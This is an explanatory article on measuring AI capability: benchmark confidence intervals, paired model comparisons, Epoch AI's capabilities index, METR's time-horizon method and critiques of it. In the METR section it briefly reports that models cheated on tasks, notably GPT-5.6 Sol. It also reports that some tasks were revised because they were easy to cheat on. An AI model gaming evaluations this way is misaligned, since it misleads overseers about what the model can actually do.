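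A score of 96% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.96 \times 0.04/198}$, or about 1.4 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from 93.3% to 98.7%.

The formula treats the questions as a random sample from a large pool of similar ones, and it accounts only for chance variation in which questions were picked. Wrong answer keys, leaked questions and poor prompts tend to shift a score in one direction, and adding more questions of the same kind doesn't reduce their effect.

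The simple interval is also misleading for scores near 100%. A model that answers 197 of 198 questions correctly gets an interval from 98.5% to 100.5%, which includes impossible scores. A model that answers all 198 correctly gets a standard error of zero, which would mean that its score involved no luck. Yet a model that answers 98.5% of such questions correctly in the long run would get all 198 right about one time in 20.

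The interval that the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927 behaves better. It contains the long-run success rates that the observed score doesn't clearly rule out. With $z = 1.96$ for a 95% interval, its ends are

$$\frac{p + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 190 correct answers out of 198, a score of 96%, this gives an interval of 92.2% to 97.9%, which extends about twice as far below the score as above it. For 198 out of 198, it gives 98.1% to 100%.

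### Questions and answers that go together

Both intervals assume that every question adds independent information. SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 software projects, so an agent that happens to know one project's code well will do better on all the tasks from that project. Such groups of related questions are clusters. If each cluster has $m$ questions and the marks within a cluster have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error grows by a factor of

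$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Suppose a test has 200 questions, four about each of 50 documents, and a model scores 80%. The simple standard error, which treats the questions as independent, is 2.8 points. If results on questions about the same document have a correlation of 0.5, the correct standard error is 4.5 points, and the 200 questions are only as informative as 80 independent ones. When each document has the same number of questions, an evaluator can account for this without estimating the correlation, by calculating the standard error from the model's average scores on the 50 documents.

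Repeated answers to the same question form a cluster too. If a model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$, and the evaluator runs the whole test $K$ times, the standard error of the overall average is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left(\mathrm{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\overline{p_i(1-p_i)}}{K}\right)}$$

where the bar means an average over questions. The first term comes from differences between questions and the second from the model's inconsistency. Only the second shrinks with more runs.

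If a model always solves half of the questions on a 200-question test and solves each of the others half the time, one run gives a standard error of 3.1 percentage points and eight runs give 2.0. More runs could not bring it below 1.8, because the test still has only 200 questions. An evaluator who treated the eight runs as 1,600 separate questions would report 1.1 points, which is much too low.

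### Comparing two models

Suppose model A answers 190 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly and model B answers 184, which gives A a lead of 3.0 percentage points. If the two models had taken separate tests, the standard error of the lead would be the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, or 2.3 points, and the lead could easily be luck. The saturation index of Akhtar and colleagues also treats the two models' errors as independent.

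But the models took the same test, and a hard question is often hard for both. A paired comparison uses only the questions on which they differ. If A alone is right on $b$ questions and B alone on $c$, the lead is $(b-c)/n$ and its standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The same two totals can come from very different patterns of answers:

| Pattern | Both wrong | Only A right | Only B right | Standard error of the lead |
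|---|---|---|---|---|
| B misses everything A misses | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1.2 points |
| No shared mistakes | 0 | 14 | 8 | 2.4 points |

If the models were equally good, each would be equally likely to do better on any question where their results differ. In the first pattern, A does better on all six, and a split that lopsided would happen by chance about 3% of the time. In the second, a split at least as lopsided as 14 to 8 would happen about 29% of the time. The totals of 190 and 184 don't show which pattern applies, so a reader needs both models' marks for every question.

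Bean and colleagues found that few benchmark builders use statistical tests to compare models, so a published one-point lead may be due to chance. An evaluator would need around 2,600 questions to reliably distinguish a model that scores 96% from one that scores 97%, if the two models' mistakes are unrelated.

### Success in several attempts

A user who can retry a task cares about more than the average score. If a model solves a task with probability $p = 0.7$ on each independent attempt, its pass@5 (the chance of at least one success in five attempts) is $1-(1-p)^5$, or 99.8%. Its pass^5 (the chance that all five attempts succeed) is $p^5$, or 16.8%.

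A mathematician whose software checks proofs automatically needs only one correct proof in five attempts, so the relevant figure for her is 99.8%. A company that wants an agent to run its payroll for five months needs all five runs to be correct, so it should look at the 16.8%. For a 90% chance of five correct runs, the agent would need a 97.9% success rate on each run.

Because an average success rate can hide large differences between tasks, evaluators should calculate both figures for each task and then take the average.

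They also have to estimate $p$ from a limited number of runs, and this introduces an error of its own. Suppose a model succeeds in seven out of ten runs of one task. Putting 0.7 into $p^5$ gives 16.8%, but estimates made this way are too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fifth power by more than an unlucky set lowers it. It is better to count groups of runs. With $c$ successes in $r$ runs,

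$$\text{pass}^k \approx \binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{r}{k}, \qquad \text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{r-c}{k}\Big/\binom{r}{k}$$

Of the 252 ways to choose five runs out of ten, 21 contain only successes, which gives an estimate of 8.3%. This is still rough for a single task, but the errors now average out over many tasks.

### One number from many benchmarks

The simplest way to combine benchmarks is a weighted average, and Artificial Analysis builds its Intelligence Index this way. HLE-Diamond has a weight of 10%, so a model that gains ten points on it gains one point on the index. GPT-6 Astra scores 57, against a median of 44 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The weights are public, and a reader who cares more about office work than physics can recalculate the index with different ones. But every model needs a result on every test, and when Artificial Analysis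 replaces tests that have become too easy, scores on the new index can't be compared with scores on the old one.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index (ECI) can compare models that were never tested on the same benchmark. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which Google DeepMind collaborated on and funded. Epoch AI says the index itself is independent.

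The method borrows from item response theory, which test designers developed to compare students who had sat different exams. Each model $m$ has a capability $C_m$, and each benchmark $b$ has a difficulty $D_b$ and a slope $\alpha_b$. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the expected score as

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)}}$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The expected score rises towards 100% as the model gets better and falls towards zero as it gets worse. LMArena uses the same curve for its ratings, with an opposing model in place of the benchmark and the same slope for every contest.

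Only differences between capabilities and difficulties affect the scores, so somebody has to choose where the scale starts and how long a point is. Epoch AI does this by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Suppose two models with those values take two invented benchmarks:

| | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| First model, 130 | 50% | 10% |
| Second model, 150 | 90% | 50% |

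The first model scores 50% on the easy benchmark, so that benchmark's difficulty is 130. By the same reasoning, the hard benchmark's difficulty is 150. The slopes are easier to find from the odds, meaning the share of correct answers divided by the share of wrong ones. On each benchmark, the second model's odds are nine times the first model's. Twenty points of capability therefore multiply the odds by nine, and both slopes are $\ln 9/20$, or about 0.11.

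A third model takes only the hard benchmark and scores 90%. Its odds are nine times those of the second model, so its capability is 170. The formula also predicts that it would score 98.8% on the easy benchmark.

Slopes usually differ between benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates a difficulty of 145.4 for both ARC-AGI and the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, but a slope of 0.21 for ARC-AGI and 0.08 for WeirdML. As a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. A score of 70% would indicate a capability of about 149 on ARC-AGI and about 156 on WeirdML.

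With real data, no set of values fits every score exactly. Epoch AI therefore estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using a Bayesian method that produces a range of plausible values for each. It reports the mean of each model's range and a 90% credible interval, which leaves out the lowest and highest 5%. The method allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near either end gives little information about how far the model is above or below the benchmark. Epoch AI fixed the values of the two reference models, so they have no interval, and every other model's interval describes its position relative to them.

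The ECI and a weighted average can measure the same progress differently. With equal weights on the two invented benchmarks, the three models average 30%, 70% and 94%. The average rises by 40 percentage points and then by 24, while the ECI rises by 20 points each time.

A weighted average also reflects somebody's view of which tests matter, whereas the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, gives more weight to more informative benchmarks. A specialised model can get a low ECI despite excelling in its field, and the index can't reflect improvements that its benchmarks don't test. The general ECI is an unreliable guide to hacking ability, for example, because its pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes a separate cyber index, which Epoch AI built by adding 34 such benchmarks.

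Epoch AI fits all the benchmark results together, so a model's ECI can change slightly when new results arrive for other models. When developers tune their models to benchmarks, the inflated scores also inflate those models' ECI. Developers may publish only their best results, but Epoch AI reduces this problem by running its own tests and collecting scores from independent leaderboards.

### The current trend

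Using data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI found that the best ECI among reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. The rate for the earlier kind of model was 6 points a year. Each rate is the slope of a straight line fitted to the models that set a record when they came out, 13 of them reasoning models and 10 of the earlier kind.

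The reasoning line also starts higher, at 137.3 in mid-September 2024, when the other line is at about 132.6. This gap of nearly five points equals about nine months of progress at the old rate. Reasoning models therefore brought a one-off gain as well as a faster pace, and a single line through all the models would not separate the two.

When Epoch AI divided the models by date instead of type, it found rates of about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, though it warned that estimates for models from before 2023 are very uncertain. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* put the rate since the start of 2024 at 15.5 points a year, with a 90% interval from 13 to 18. The more recent estimate of 14 is within that interval, so there is little reason to think that progress has slowed since then.

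If the trend continues, the line will reach 170 on 1 January 2027. The 90% interval for a record-setting model released that day is 166 to 176. This allows for uncertainty in the line and for the scatter of models around it, but not for a change in the trend.

The index can't reliably rank models that are close together:

| Model | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 |
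| GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 161.6 | 158.9–164.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 161.1 | 158.7–164.4 |

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equally good. Uncertainty about a shared benchmark's difficulty widens both models' intervals, but it may hardly affect the gap between them because it shifts both scores in a similar way. The right check is to calculate the gap for every plausible set of values and see how often one model comes out ahead. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) lists direct comparison of models as one advantage of the Bayesian method.

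### One capability or several?

The ECI gives each model a single capability score, which Ho and colleagues admit is an oversimplification. They defend it in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) mainly on the grounds that researchers had hardly tested any method of combining different benchmarks, so it made sense to try the simplest first.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested the assumption on a copy of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. The data cover twelve benchmarks and 421 configurations, each of which is one model at one effort setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all twelve benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are meant to represent paid work: GDPval, Terminal-Bench and two tests of conversational agents from the τ-Bench family.

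Every pair of the twelve benchmarks is positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Factor analysis is a way to find a small number of hidden quantities, or factors, that would explain such correlations. Zhu compared the real scores with random data of the same size and kept only factors that explained more than chance would. Only the first factor met this test. The second had a strength of 0.91, while random data often produce a second factor as strong as 1.57.

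Zhu also extracted three factors, which the rule did not justify, to see how dominant the first was. The first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share, and release date explained about half of the differences between models on it ($R^2 = 0.505$). A model's position on this factor therefore partly reflects how new it is. The factor still captures a real difference, since newer models are better.

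Zhu then removed the part of each score that release date could predict. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 points to 59.6%, just short of the 15-point drop that Zhu had set in advance as the threshold for a large effect. But the 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so with 96 configurations, the data can't show whether removing the date makes a big difference or none.

In his other test, Zhu hid each of the four work benchmarks in turn and predicted its scores from the other eleven benchmarks. A simple average of the eleven explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81% and reduced the typical error by about 9%. The improvement is small but unlikely to be due to chance, since the 95% interval for the reduction in squared error, 0.019 to 0.055, excludes zero. Three factors also predicted seven of the eight remaining benchmarks better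 than the average did.

These results come from linear methods, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results. With tree methods, which sort models into groups by a series of yes-or-no conditions, the single index did better instead. The linear methods deserve more trust because they predicted the hidden scores more accurately. But Zhu's plan didn't specify a method in advance, so the finding is less certain than the interval suggests.

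The two tests' results are compatible, because a second ability can improve predictions a little even if it is too weak to stand out from random noise in 96 configurations. The number of factors also depends on the rule for counting them. Earlier studies that Zhu cites found one, three or eight factors, using different models, benchmarks and rules.

A single index loses little information when used to track progress over several years. A buyer choosing between models released in the same month has more reason to look at individual benchmarks, because the shared effect of release date doesn't help distinguish those models. Zhu's results can't show whether the four work benchmarks predict success at real work, since all the evidence comes from one leaderboard.

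### What one point means

Epoch AI's *FAQ* describes the ECI as linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. It also treats a steeper line as faster progress. Both claims require a scale with equal steps, like Celsius. There is a strong argument that no current measure of AI capability has such a scale.

The three models from the worked example, at 130, 150 and 170, show the problem. Give them strengths of 1, 9 and 81 instead, and give the two benchmarks difficulties of 1 and 9. Then replace the logistic formula with

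$$\text{expected score} = \frac{\text{strength}}{\text{strength} + \text{difficulty}}$$

The second model should still score 9/(9+1), or 90%, on the easy benchmark and 9/(9+9), or 50%, on the hard one, and every other score is also unchanged. But progress is steady on the first scale, while on the second the last improvement is nine times as large as the one before it. No benchmark result could show which scale is right, because both predict the same results.

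Scores can therefore show that one model is better than another, but the size of the gap depends on the scale. When the ECI was launched, a gain of about 5 points corresponded to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, so linear growth in the ECI corresponded to exponential growth in the time horizon.

This affects any claim that progress has accelerated. Gains rose from 6 to 14 points a year, but the slower gains were mostly below 138 points and the faster ones mostly above it. If a point above 138 represented less than half as much real capability as a point below it, progress would not have accelerated.

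The choice of benchmarks creates a different problem. Epoch AI prefers benchmarks that current models haven't saturated, so the mix changes as models improve. If most of the tests added since 2024 involved mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, which reasoning models are especially good at, the index would rise faster even if those models improved more slowly at everything else. The ECI formula allows for differences in benchmarks' difficulty and slope, but it assumes that every benchmark follows the same shape of curve and measures the same single capability. Zhu's prediction test suggests that the single-capability assumption is only approximately true.

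The best reply to the first problem is that the trend changed abruptly. Smoothly stretching or squeezing a scale can turn a straight line into a curve, but it doesn't remove a sharp bend. Removing the bend would require the scale to change at just the level the best models had reached when reasoning models appeared, and there is no obvious reason why it should. Other measures also show a bend. Epoch AI tested four measures, including the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and a combined mathematics index. It found that the time horizon's growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

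This reply is weaker against the second problem. A new mix of tests could produce a sharp bend, because it would have arrived at about the same time as the reasoning models. The other measures aren't fully independent either, since mathematics and long software tasks are also areas where these models do well. The evidence makes a real change of pace in 2024 more likely than not, at least in mathematics and software, but it doesn't support the claim that AI in general now improves more than twice as fast.

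Ho and colleagues report that in simulations their method could detect a doubling in the pace of progress within two to three months, which is useful if the index is to serve as an early warning. But the simulated data followed the method's own assumptions. The result therefore shows how quickly a bend in the index would become visible, but not whether it would reflect a change in capability.

Some claims about speed don't depend on the scale. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had an ECI of 157.3 when it came out in July 2026. The first model to exceed that level was GPT-5.4 Pro, released in March. Kimi K3's lag of a little over four months would be the same on any scale that keeps the models in the same order, although the margins of error on both scores make it uncertain by a few months.

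Epoch AI could also test how much the acceleration depends on its choices by refitting the index with a differently shaped curve, or by scoring each model only on benchmarks that existed before the model did. If the acceleration disappeared, that would be strong evidence that the method had produced it. If it remained, critics could still object that the older benchmarks cover too narrow a range of abilities, but they would have to explain why the acceleration appears on tests that weren't designed with reasoning models in mind.

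## Measuring capability by the length of tasks

A point on the ECI has no meaning outside the index. METR measures capability in a more familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced this measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in the real world.

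### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR starts by choosing tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained and has a result that a program can check. The task also has to be a single piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. Debugging a complicated system can count as one long task, since each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

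Next, METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as fast as they can, usually with the same instructions and tools as the agents. These people have about five years of relevant experience on average, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who tested the task for quality.

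METR then gives the model a harness, adjusts the harness on a small set of practice tasks, and runs the model six times on each of the remaining tasks. Reviewers look for runs in which the model used up its token budget or cheated. Cheating made a large difference to the result for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. If $t$ is the time a person needs, the predicted chance that the model succeeds is

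$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope, which says how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The ECI uses the same curve, but it estimates each benchmark's difficulty from the models' own scores, while METR takes a task's difficulty from human times.

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6 per doubling. Each time the task's length halves, the odds of success grow by a factor of $e^{0.6}$, or about 1.8. A 15-minute task is two halvings from 60 minutes, so the odds are $e^{1.2}$, or 3.3 to 1, a 77% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1, which takes $\ln 4/0.6$, or 2.3 halvings, so the 80% horizon is about 12 minutes.

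| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 15 minutes | 77% |
| 30 minutes | 65% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 2 hours | 35% |
| 4 hours | 23% |

With a flatter slope of 0.4, a model with the same 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of only 5 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5's curve was about that flat. Its first published horizons were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

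To estimate the trend, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the time the horizon takes to double.

### What a two-hour horizon means

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks by how long they take people, not by how long the model works. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look fewer things up. An agent may also run unattended all night and still fail at a task that a person could finish in an hour.

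The 50% chance is also an average across tasks, and the chance on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's first set of tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Rerunning it after a failure would therefore often have wasted money.

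METR bases a task's length on the time it would take a capable person who is new to the project, such as a new hire or a freelancer. A task that METR counts as two hours might take the person who wrote the code twenty minutes. The time horizon also applies only to the kinds of task that METR tests. In other fields, METR found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

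### From one hour to the limit of the tasks

When the measure was introduced, frontier models had a time horizon of about an hour, which had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a summary of the paper, says that the time a task took humans strongly predicted whether a model would succeed at it. It attributes this to agents having more trouble stringing many actions together than with any single step.

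In January METR (2026) released Time Horizon 1.1. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, often because a description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or the task was easy to cheat on. The total rose from 170 to 228. METR also moved to a different harness and re-estimated 14 models. The table gives some of the 50% horizons in minutes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Model | First version | Version 1.1 |
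|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) |

The estimates for old models mostly fell and those for new models rose, which made progress look faster even though the models had not changed. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and says that the change of harness explains only a small part of the difference. Any doubling time could therefore be off by about a fifth because of the choice of tasks alone.

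Long tasks were the weak point of version 1.1. It had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them. The times for the other 26 were estimates.

In March, METR (2026) reported that it had fixed a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps a fitted curve from taking extreme values. The fix shortened the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less. METR warned that, as models solved more of the tasks, its results were becoming more sensitive to choices about how to fit the curve.

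The curve's position can only be estimated well if the model fails often enough. If the longest tasks take 16 hours and the model solves 60% of them, its horizon is about 26 hours with a slope of 0.6. If it solves 70%, the horizon is about 43 hours with the same slope and nearly 70 hours with a slope of 0.4. With ten tasks of that length, one lucky solution is enough to raise the success rate from 60% to 70%.

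The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, was 12 hours, with an interval from 5 to 66. That was twice the estimate for GPT-5.2, released only two months earlier. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out that nobody could tell whether progress had sped up or the result was a statistical accident. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

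METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the expanded suite "nearly saturated". In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at the top of the chart and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. From then on, the chart could show that a new model was very good at these tasks, but not how much better it was than the last one.

### The November 2026 update

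METR responded with a new set of tasks, TH2. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues used it to test publicly available models on abilities that matter for automating AI research (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). According to Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, TH2 includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks (*METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026).

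On tasks that a program can check, the horizon kept growing exponentially, doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows tenfold in a year, compared with a little more than threefold at the old seven-month pace. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within the interval of 107 to 161 days that METR gave in January for the doubling time since 2023. The new figure is therefore not good evidence of a further acceleration.

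Longer tasks make it possible to measure more capable models, but human timings for them are harder to get. Timing three people on a 100-hour task takes 300 hours of expert work, and some of them may give up. Evaluators therefore have to rely more on estimates of how long tasks take, and errors in these estimates can affect both the time horizons of individual models and the trend across models.

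If every task's time is twice what it should be, every model's horizon doubles and the doubling time stays the same. But if only tasks above eight hours have inflated times, because people overestimate how long big projects take, the doubling time will be wrong. For example, a model with a true horizon of 4 hours would be measured correctly, but one released eight months later with a true horizon of 16 hours would be measured at 32 hours. The measured doubling time would be 2.7 months instead of four. If people underestimate big projects instead, which is at least as common, progress will look too slow.

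**Tasks that need judgement.** METR also gave models work that no program can grade. In one exercise, models had to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's researchers scored the designs. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people.

Newsroom America reports that METR employees considered none of the evaluations that AI models designed useful. It also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach a level METR calls "borderline above the bar" in this exercise, while models a year ago were "clearly below the bar". Both statements can be true if an evaluation can meet the bar without being useful.

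Either way, models have improved at this task but remain well behind METR's own researchers. Their rate of improvement is much harder to determine. The grades "clearly below" and "borderline above" have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

A plausible reason models are weaker here is how they are trained. Developers get large improvements from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works well when software can check each attempt, as in mathematics and programming, but badly when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. The tasks that are easiest to put in a benchmark are therefore also the easiest to train models to do. A time horizon based on them will probably overstate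 progress on other work, even if every task is sound and no answers have leaked.

Sayash Kapoor, an advocate of open-world evaluation, welcomed the more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

### Unrealistic tasks and few human timings

Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that the chart provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He first objects that the tasks are unrealistic, drawing much of his evidence from METR's own paper. The tasks are all scored automatically, and none involves working with or against other agents. Few require careful use of a limited resource, and few have severe consequences for mistakes, whereas an engineer who deletes a customer's database can't simply try again.

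METR accepts most of this. It describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and reports that agents did worse on the messier ones. It also found that performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. But METR thinks the trend is still informative, while Witkin thinks a trend on contrived tasks can't be carried over to real ones.

Witkin also complains that METR relies on a very small and biased sample of people. Most of METR's testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities. They may be faster than the average professional, which would make tasks look shorter than they are. But they don't know the project they are working on, which makes tasks look longer. METR believes its times are probably too long overall.

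In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, LessWrong user ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to account for uncertain human completion times, failed human attempts and tasks that nobody completed. METR's method ignores failed attempts, so a task that defeats half of the people who try it can look easier than it is. Counting these attempts raised horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a two-hour horizon might be anything from 52 minutes to 4.6 hours.

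The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. However, ErnestScribbler could not test how the result would change if METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people. In that case, those tasks would seem shorter than they are, recent models' horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than METR's estimate.

Even large errors affect forecasts surprisingly little if they change every horizon by the same factor. If all horizons were ten times too long, a forecast of when models would reach a given task length would be off by 3.3 doublings, which is about two years at the old pace and one year at the new one.

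METR also points to similar trends in other fields as evidence that its result doesn't depend on one set of tasks. A reply on the Transformer newsletter's site, apparently by Witkin, objects that these comparisons share METR's faults, because many of the times are guesses by the people who labelled the tasks, the tasks are just as artificial, and developers tune their models for all of them. This is a good reason not to count the other fields as independent confirmation, but it doesn't show that the trend is wrong. Better evidence would have to come from work that nobody designed as a test.

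### The 50% mark and the fitted curve

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects to the 50% threshold. He was responding to some people's worry that Mythos Preview had broken the chart. He argues that the model did so only at an arbitrary success rate, and that the same tasks would leave plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%. Marcus considers reliability the main problem with current AI, and he argues that a chart based on a 50% success rate doesn't address it.

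He is right that a 50% horizon is a poor guide for someone who wants to hand over work without checking it. But horizons at higher success rates are harder to measure than he suggests. In the example with a 60-minute horizon, the 99% horizon would be about 18 seconds. METR would need many tasks that short, and timing people on them would be difficult. If two in every hundred tasks had faulty scoring, even a perfect model could not reach 99%. METR gives similar reasons for not reporting the 99% horizon, and adds that the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends.

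The 80% horizon has its own weakness. METR (2026) explains in a January note on the measure's limitations that its curve has only two parameters, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. A model that gets better at very long tasks can therefore have a lower 80% horizon. For example, if the 50% horizon rose from 60 to 90 minutes while the slope flattened from 0.6 to 0.4, the calculated 80% horizon would drop from 12 minutes to 8, even if the model still did just as well on short tasks.

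METR says a more flexible curve would be better. It kept the simple one partly so that people would understand the method, and partly because the 80% horizon began as an afterthought. Marcus's preferred number therefore depends more on the shape of the curve than the number he criticises does.

The choice of curve has less effect on the past trend. A commenter on the LessWrong post *how to game the metr plot* notes that many other curves fit the success rates reasonably well and still produce exponential growth.

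*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four models of progress to the version 1.1 data. The models fit past results about equally well but give very different forecasts. Over a few years, a constant doubling time looks almost the same as one that slowly shrinks, especially when the latest points have the widest confidence intervals.

METR defends its exponential trend by arguing that it fitted the models released up to March 2025 much better than a linear or hyperbolic trend did, and says it has seen no sign of growth slowing. This is a reasonable case for describing the past with one doubling time, but it can't rule out a change of pace since March 2025. Anyone who extends the trend by two years is therefore relying on an assumption that the data can't test.

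### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

In 2026 AI companies began to publish how often agents complete the tasks their own staff give them. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses these figures to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates based on METR's chart are 41 and 33 times as long. He says the gap is growing, because the length of task that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than would be expected from METR's chart.

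OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the November report behind the OpenAI figure, gives these estimated success rates for research tasks:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

These rates are consistent with Naam's figure. If each band is represented by its midpoint on a logarithmic scale (2.8 and 5.7 hours), a logistic curve through the October rates gives a 50% horizon of about 2.2 hours and an 80% horizon of about 16 minutes. The match is partly luck, because Naam raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous requests, unsolvable tasks and faulty tools. Two points are also a weak basis for an estimate so far outside their range.

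His claim about growth depends heavily on the 80% threshold. Curves through the same four rates give these horizons:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% horizon barely changed, but the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than METR's trend. The improvement is visible even without fitting a curve, since agents did better in October on tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March on tasks half as long.

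One possible reason for the difference is that some real tasks are impossible for any agent, for instance because the request is unclear. Suppose that 10% of tasks are impossible, and that the model has the 60-minute horizon and 0.6 slope from the earlier example on the rest. The 50% horizon falls from 60 minutes to 46, but the 80% horizon falls from 12 minutes to 5. Naam corrects for this and says that his conclusions still hold, but an 80% horizon remains very sensitive to the size of the correction.

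The multiples of 33 and 41 also depend on estimates. Naam didn't have METR measurements for the models that OpenAI and Google use, so he estimated their horizons from ECI scores, using the rule that a five-point increase doubles the horizon. An error of three points, which is normal for a recent model, changes the estimated horizon by a factor of about 1.5.

More importantly, METR times outsiders who have never seen the project, whereas a company naturally thinks of how long its own staff would need. Naam mentions estimates that an expert in the field could be up to ten times faster than METR's testers. A full tenfold difference would reduce the gaps to factors of about 3 and 4. The rest could come from unclear requests, dependence on other people's work and stricter standards for a finished result, all of which METR's tasks mostly leave out.

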